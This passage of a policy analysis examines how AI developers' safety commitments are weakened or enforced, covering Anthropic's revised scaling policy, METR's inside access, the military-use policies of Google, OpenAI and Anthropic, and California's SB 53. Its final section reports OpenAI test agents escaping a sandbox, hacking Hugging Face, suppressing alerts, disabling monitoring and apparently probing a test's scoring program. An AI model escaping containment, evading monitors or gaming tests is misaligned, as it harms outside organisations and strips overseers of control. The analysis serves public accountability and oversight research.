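3. A developer that pauses loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.

If all three hold, a lone pause could leave the world less safe, and a company should not bind itself to one. Anthropic added that the old promise had become harder to keep, partly because governments had moved slowly. Anthropic's own tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic quotes a report by the research organisation RAND that describes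 security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

The premise about total danger is true, but how much follows from it depends on the kind of risk. Take a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen and can get it equally well from any of five models. Withdrawing one of them achieves almost nothing. But some dangers come from each developer separately, such as a model that sabotages its own developer's safety work. Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe in this way, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does so is

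1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If one developer pauses and the rest carry on as before, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent. For the pause to backfire, the risk from each of the remaining four would have to rise from 1 per cent to more than about 1.25 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why Anthropic needs to show that its absence would make its rivals substantially more dangerous, not just that they would carry on.

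If Anthropic paused, rivals might win the customers and researchers it lost, and legislators might hear less from the company most willing to discuss the dangers. But rivals might also slow down, because a company with no close competitor behind it has less reason to rush. Anthropic did not estimate either effect, and said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. OpenAI's temporary training pauses in 2026 provide little evidence, since they were much shorter than a pause that might have to last until researchers solved a hard technical problem.

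Whether a pause ends a company's safety research depends mainly on how long the pause lasts. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company would arrange its finances before any pause, and during one it would work on the missing safeguards while customers kept the models they already had. This seems workable for several months. After two years, though, Anthropic's best model would be far behind other companies' models, and research on it might reveal little about the systems that had become dangerous.

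Critics object less to these premises than to when Anthropic acted on them. A promise to pause reassures outsiders mainly when pausing would hurt the company, because a company with little to lose might well have paused anyway. If the promise lapses once rivals make it hard to keep, it adds little to the company's existing preferences. Competition was also foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise. In the discussion below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only if others did, it could have written that. The commenter read the old policy as unconditional and therefore considered the change "massive". The 2023 footnote about other companies' models supports that reading. So does GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, which describes the original commitment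 as one to pause if Anthropic could not implement adequate safeguards in time.

Anthropic has a good answer to part of this. It could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels so loosely that any model would pass, but it rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Openly withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping one that has no effect, and outsiders can plan around it. But the three premises only support making the pause conditional on what rivals do. They don't justify letting Anthropic decide whether the condition is met. It could have promised, for instance, to pause unless an independent body found that a competitor had a comparable model with weaker safeguards. That promise is compatible with the premises, and outsiders could have enforced it more easily than version 3.0.

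### Reports in place of the promise

Anthropic now mostly promises to explain itself rather than to pause. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of security and safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals, one of which was to launch research projects on unusually strong security. It can change the goals, but says it will try not to lower one merely because it failed to reach it.

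The risk reports are more substantial. Every three to six months, Anthropic must describe the dangers of its models, its safeguards, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve it. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can approve it.

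An outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions. The reviewer then sees a nearly complete version and publishes an opinion. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request reviews in other cases and has had to approve the reviewer, which makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly one. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, although Anthropic had said its models did not yet require an outside review.

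### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic went further and announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant to them, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators could see that material and report their conclusions.

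Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require "narrowly defined" redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

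Few other evaluators have such terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report under an arrangement that requires Anthropic's approval to publish. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, a weakness the White House accord shares.

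The first results appeared three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than Reuters had described. METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was able to disclose the removals and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

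Those redactions matter more because METR was assessing how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. The remaining duties to delay depend on whether a model counts as highly capable, which is defined by the same kind of acceleration. If the company and its critics ever disagree about whether a model has reached that point, the public will have METR's conclusion but little of the evidence behind it. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusts METR completely cannot tell how another expert would have judged it.

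Even so, this monitoring is far better than in 2023, when outsiders depended on what Anthropic chose to publish about its own tests. But the obligation weakened as the monitoring improved. In 2023, an evaluator with full access could have caught Anthropic training a model without the promised safeguards. In 2026, the same discovery would usually justify a critical report, but Anthropic could carry on without violating its policy.

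### Google's list of things it would not build

Google's promise began with a staff revolt. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles with a list of four applications that the company would not pursue:

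- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it);
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people;
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
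- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. He also wrote that the company would adapt its approach as it learned more.

The list affected at least one large decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. But nobody outside the company, such as a court or an auditor, could rule on a disputed case. In 2024 nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts, which they thought violated the principles. They cited reports about Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli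 government. Google replied that the contract did not cover military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version that has no list of forbidden applications. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. The new principles still mention international law and human rights, but as standards for oversight and no longer as limits on what the company will build.

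This argument resembles Anthropic's, since both companies feared leaving the field to less scrupulous rivals. Google's is harder to test because Google named no condition under which it would restore the old ban. The argument may justify some military work, such as defence against cyberattacks, but the 2018 list already permitted that.

The union that represents some Google workers complained that the company had dropped the commitment without consulting employees, and human-rights groups also criticised the decision. There was no protest on the scale of those in 2018, and Google faced no known legal penalty. Its parent company's shares fell about 7 per cent the next day, but the company had also just reported disappointing cloud revenue and plans for heavy spending, so the fall is poor evidence of what investors thought about weapons.

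### OpenAI's ban on military use

OpenAI's usage policy limited what customers could do with its models, whereas Google had limited what it would build. Until January 2024, the policy prohibited activities with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. OpenAI could enforce these rules by closing a customer's account, but nobody could enforce them against OpenAI if it decided to serve a military customer.

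On 10 January 2024 OpenAI published a shorter policy without the words "military and warfare". The news site *The Intercept* reported the change two days later. The new policy still barred customers from using the models to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI first said it had wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It then acknowledged a more specific reason, that some national-security work fitted its mission. It was already working with the Pentagon's research agency on tools to secure open-source software, and it was unclear whether the old wording allowed this.

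That is a reasonable ground for exempting cybersecurity, but OpenAI removed the whole category. This made it unclear whether its policy allows work that supports a military operation without directly injuring anyone, such as sorting intelligence reports. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, to improve defences against drones. Some employees objected internally, but the partnership went ahead. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. As in Google's case, no regulator or court is known to have penalised the company for changing its policy.

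### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had relaxed its usual terms for national-security customers but still prohibited the government from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". These phrases come from the later court opinion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

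In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, the day Anthropic's weaker safety policy took effect, he met Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days.

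This designation restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon, so it went further than a customer switching suppliers because it dislikes the terms. Hegseth relied on two statutes. One concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national-security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Anthropic challenged the use of each statute in a separate court.

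The government argued that the armed forces could not depend on a model that might refuse to work, because a refusal during an operation could get people killed. It produced evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a violation of its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The concern is serious, and there is also a principled case that elected governments should decide how to fight, within the law, without a private company's permission. But the concern is mainly a reason not to buy Claude for combat systems, and a weaker reason to restrict a contractor that uses Claude for routine software on a Pentagon project.

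In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that its designation under the "adversary" statute was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found that the government had punished the company for its public statements about AI policy, which the Constitution protects, and permanently barred the government from enforcing that designation.

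On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 act, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The vote was two to one. The majority did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without hostile intent, but held that the 2018 act doesn't require such intent. The dissenting judge thought it does. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also relied on Claude's past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

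The Pentagon had skipped procedures that the act requires before an exclusion, but the court held that the error was harmless. The judges also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. That finding helped the government against the free-speech claim, but it also means that, by the court's account, Anthropic's limits led to the penalty.

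The first section's condition for deterrence, p × L > G, needs another term here. If somebody will impose a cost K on a company for keeping its promise, fear of the sanction is enough only if

p × L > G + K

No authority would have fined Anthropic for dropping its limits on military use, so the only penalty would have been any loss of trust among customers and staff. Keeping the limits meant losing business from the Pentagon and from contractors that stopped using Claude as a precaution. On financial grounds alone, the company had strong reason to accept Hegseth's term, but it refused. Its refusal is some evidence that conviction or concern for reputation can lead a company to keep a promise that nobody enforces, though few companies could afford to lose a customer of that size.

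The limits were also hard to enforce. If Anthropic could not reach the military's version of Claude after delivery, it presumably could not see how the military used it either, and would have had to rely on the Pentagon to report its own violations.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse expected it to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed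 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Until the court acts, the exclusion stays in force, and its effects may extend to other developers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could turn a law traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers into one the government can use against American companies whose restrictions interfere with its operations. A developer considering a limit on military use now has to expect that the Pentagon may treat the limit as a security risk.

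## Laws that bind developers to their own safety rules

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has required large AI developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A court can now fine a developer for breaking what used to be a voluntary promise, but the developer still chooses most of the framework's content and can rewrite it.

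### What SB 53 requires

The act, available in full as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties, such as reporting incidents, apply to all these frontier developers. Only large developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates, must have a framework. The fines also apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident faces no fine under the act.

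The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as setting danger thresholds, choosing safeguards, using outside evaluators, protecting model weights and managing the risks of using its models internally. The act doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

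A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it deploys a new model. The act defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. That definition would have made it harder for Google to argue in 2025 that the model card for an "experimental" public release could wait. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

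A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It covers death or injury after someone gains access to model weights or a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Without such harm, a developer must report an incident only if a model deceives the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Suppose H-4, the model of the hypothetical developer Halden, broke into a hospital's computers and copied its records without hurting anyone. SB 53 would not require Halden to report the break-in unless H-4 had also deceived Halden in that way.

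The public will not see the individual reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year.

### Employees as monitors

According to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025), the legislature removed a requirement for independent audits from the bill before passing it. Much of the monitoring therefore depends on employees willing to report their employer.

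SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from reporting, or punish them for reporting, what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

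These rules protect reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists. An engineer outside the safety teams has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking and may not protect a warning about a danger that breaks no rule.

Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework or the reporting rules. A court can then fine the company up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but the act contains no fine for executives. In November 2025 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", whom his office would need in order to dispute a developer's account of its own tests.

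### What a developer may still change

A developer can weaken its framework without breaking SB 53. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to give advance notice or get an official's approval, and the act sets no standard for the justification.

In the first section's example, H-4 failed its test on Monday, Halden changed the rule on Tuesday and customers had the model on Wednesday. Under SB 53, Halden could wait up to 30 days to publish the change and its justification, which could simply be that competitors had released similar models. A court might hold that the old rule remained binding until Halden published the new one, since the act requires a company to publish the framework it follows. But the act does not settle the point, and no court is known to have ruled on it.

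Halden could not use Tuesday's amendment to excuse a breach on Monday, and the amended framework would still have to address all ten subjects. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If Halden told customers on Wednesday that H-4 had passed the original test, the attorney general could seek a fine for that statement even if the release was lawful.

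### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the act came within six weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place a safeguard the rating required, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

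The dispute concerns one entry in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has one column describing the risk from each dangerous capability and another listing the safeguards. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column includes "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment … for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. Misalignment safeguards protect a company from its own model, which might, for instance, deceive its staff or sabotage their research.

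OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if the model also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" do appear in the table, but in the risk column. In the model's system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify what it meant. The company told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy and that it was confident it complied with SB 53.

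The Midas Project's reading fits the text better than OpenAI's. A separate table in the framework already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with a High rating, so the cybersecurity entry would add very little if it also applied only to autonomous models. OpenAI's reading is still possible, since a safeguard normally addresses the risk described beside it.

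Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. Its evidence was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80 per cent of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, against 53 per cent for its predecessor, which OpenAI took as a sign of improved autonomy over long tasks. But when Irregular, an outside security company, tested the model on a benchmark of multi-stage attacks, it solved none of the challenges. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards on either reading. OpenAI did monitor the model's internal use, but not in real time, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report.

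Whether OpenAI violated SB 53 also depends on whether the Preparedness Framework was the framework SB 53 required it to publish. The Midas Project assumed it was, but in May OpenAI named a different document. If the Preparedness Framework didn't count and OpenAI had no other framework in February, it would still have violated the law by failing to publish one. In July, after OpenAI's test agents had hacked another company, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards.

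### The missing risk tiers

The document OpenAI named in May, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing capability for each risk except manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory.

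In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Since May, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project objected in particular that OpenAI had published no assessment of loss of control.

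OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. It had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, giving Astra the highest level, "Critical", for cybersecurity.

In its newer framework, OpenAI says it estimates systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". It could therefore argue that assigning a tier was not practicable, especially for loss of control, where it calls most of the tiers exploratory. OpenAI also does not explicitly promise in the framework to publish the tiers.

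Other passages weaken that defence. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk. SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of such assessments and their results by the day it releases a model. Unless the Midas Project overlooked a published summary for Astra, OpenAI either did not publish the required summary or did not do an assessment that its framework describes as current practice.

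The omission matters less for cyberattacks. OpenAI's definition of Tier 3 in cyber offence is almost identical to its definition of Critical in the Preparedness Framework, so anyone who knew Astra's rating could work out the tier. The Midas Project's strongest complaint concerns loss of control, because the 2025 Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating for it. The framework covers parts of the problem, such as AI that improves itself and models that undermine their safeguards, but a reader cannot derive a tier from those parts.

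By early December 2026, nobody was known to have filed an action under SB 53 against OpenAI or any other developer. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Its November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on other laws, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

### What the fine is worth

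If a court found three violations and imposed the maximum for each, OpenAI would pay $3 million. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the company's revenue at a rate of nearly $70 billion a year, which OpenAI has not confirmed. A year has 525,600 minutes, so at that rate OpenAI would take in the amount of the fine in

($3 million ÷ $70 billion) × 525,600 ≈ 23 minutes

A court might instead count each of the four risk categories as a separate violation for each of the three models, which would make the maximum penalty $12 million, or about an hour and a half of revenue.

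A fine of this size can easily fail to meet the condition for deterrence, p × L > G. Suppose skipping an assessment let OpenAI release a model one day earlier, which raised that day's revenue by 1 per cent. OpenAI would gain about $1.9 million, more than the $1 million maximum for one violation, even if it were certain to be caught. Skipping safeguards could save much more. In August, OpenAI said that stronger security for training and testing its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Fortune, 2026).

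A lawsuit can cost far more than the fine, however. The attorney general could demand internal emails and test results, and SB 53 helps by requiring companies to keep for five years whatever they redact from their published documents. Evidence revealed in court might alarm customers or lead to further lawsuits. A judge might also order a company to change how it tests its models, which could delay products for months. Bonta's November suit asks the court to order changes and the surrender of profits, according to the Associated Press.

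These consequences are real, but only some of them come from SB 53. Its enforcement clause for developers provides for fines and does not mention orders to change their conduct. Attorney General Bonta is seeking such orders under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in force. The wider consequences also deter a developer only if it expects him to sue, and it may reasonably doubt that he will after two public sets of allegations and no known action under SB 53.

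### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, so monitoring should depend less on employees.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 adds annual audits from 2028, and California passed a law on AI auditors, Assembly Bill 1405, in 2026. Audits make it harder for a company to break its framework unnoticed, but they don't improve a weak framework. Khan (2026) noted in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that under a similar requirement in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, the auditor would test whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions justified.

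OpenAI's proposal would also replace state laws on the same risks with a federal one. Khan warned that if Congress did this before federal testing methods existed, the state rules would disappear with nothing ready to replace them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator much stronger powers. The Act itself requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, so a company cannot remove those duties by editing its framework. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $70 billion,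 that is $2.1 billion, compared with the $3 million that OpenAI might owe in California.

A withdrawal would remove the model from the European market, but the developer could keep the weights and sell access elsewhere. There is no public report of the Commission fining a developer or ordering a withdrawal under these powers so far. Companies also partly determine their own European duties, since those that sign the EU's code of practice write their own frameworks under it. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its European framework. However, the Commission can find such a framework inadequate, whereas California's attorney general can mainly enforce what the company wrote.

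### Whether the law rewards vague promises

The main objection to SB 53 is that a company can protect itself by promising less. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that gave dishonest answers more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later xAI released a coding model that did so 71.9 per cent of the time, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This account comes from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's case. SB 53 was not yet in force, but the same release today would give the attorney general an unusually simple case, so a cautious lawyer at xAI might advise removing the numerical limit from the framework.

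Some companies now keep their more detailed commitments outside the document that legally binds them. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI's two documents differ in a similar way. The Preparedness Framework requires misalignment safeguards in wording specific enough to cause the February dispute. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI named as its legal framework three months later, commits the company only to "appropriate safety mitigations", without assigning specific safeguards to specific tiers.

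This fits the objection but doesn't prove that the law caused the vagueness. OpenAI wrote its newer framework to satisfy European rules as well, and Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" throughout company frameworks before SB 53 took effect.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, defends the law's lack of detailed standards. According to Gallagher, Ball argues that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best safety practices, and that technologists should take the lead. The loss-of-control tiers support his argument, because experts have no agreed way to measure that risk. If a legislature had written a specific test into law in 2025, it might have required companies to keep using a bad one.

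Precise promises can also distort a company's judgment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But if a precise promise makes failing a test very damaging to a company, the company has a strong reason to design a test its model will pass, so someone independent needs to do the testing.

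Ball's argument is a good reason to keep technical methods out of a statute, but it does not justify letting a company weaken its framework first and explain later. A rule requiring companies to publish a weaker framework 60 days before it takes effect would work with any technology, if it allowed exceptions for emergencies. A rule requiring the legally binding framework to include every safety commitment the company advertises would also work with any technology, though companies might respond by advertising fewer.

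Gallagher would no longer let companies write the standards. She points to American accounting, where an independent board supervised by a federal regulator writes the standards that auditors apply to companies. An AI standards board could not yet set a sound pass mark for loss of control, because nobody agrees on the test. But it could require each company to name the test it uses, the result that would stop a release and the date by which it will publish the outcome. Under such a rule, the attorney general could have settled the September complaint about Astra by checking whether OpenAI had published a result on time.

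## OpenAI's escaped test agents and the regulators' response

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were active there for about two and a half days.

Hugging Face reported that the agents reached no customer content other than five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The known damage was therefore modest. Regulators took an interest mainly because OpenAI had told the public that it kept such tests under control.

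### What OpenAI had said about its tests

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. It says OpenAI had also described robust monitoring and secure sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep a model from escaping and doing real damage. These are the state's paraphrases, and OpenAI's exact words will matter in court because a company can defend a claim of "robust" monitoring much more easily than a claim of "constant" oversight.

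The state alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the sandbox and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its defences could not contain the models.

After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In August it said that the main model involved was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Developers can have a good reason to reduce safeguards, since they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But they then depend more heavily on the sandbox and on the people watching the model, and OpenAI had vouched for both.

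OpenAI can point to at least one public warning, its February admission that it did not monitor internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex in real time. The admission concerned a different activity, but it makes it harder to argue that OpenAI always claimed to monitor everything.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed the attack, and OpenAI might then have taken much longer to find out.

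Several other incidents came to light afterwards. The June entry in the table is an allegation by California.

| When | What the agents did | How it became known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | Obtained non-public data from Australian government websites | It came to light after the July attack |
| 9 to 13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents on 21 July |
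| By late September | Interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of two US agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau | OpenAI disclosed it after reviewing its models' activity |
| 20 September | Escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot | OpenAI reported it within days |
| By early October | Proved able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring inside OpenAI | OpenAI reported it |

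IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) is the source for the Australian entry, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* is the source for the one on government websites in the United States. California also alleges that agents reached foreign government databases holding sensitive health information and that a swarm of them gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

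On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report on the July attack. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety research groups, published reports on the same day. METR, which examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, found that some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Even with detailed records, METR and Hugging Face's investigators did not fully agree on why the agents had attacked. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring program worked, while Hugging Face's investigators, who had reconstructed about 17,600 actions, believed that the agents were after test materials such as reference solutions.

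These reports gave outsiders far more information about one attack than OpenAI's assurances had given them about its tests in general. But an evaluator who studies the records of one incident cannot tell how many others there were. The public learned the number only from the lawsuit. California says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the day of the suit.

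On these figures, the public knew of about a third of the incidents, and only a government with the power to demand answers obtained the total. That total is OpenAI's own count and does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. Some incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have needed time to investigate them before publishing.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI twice held back some of its training after the attack. On 18 August it announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). As worded, the pause did not necessarily cover training for other purposes. OpenAI separately delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

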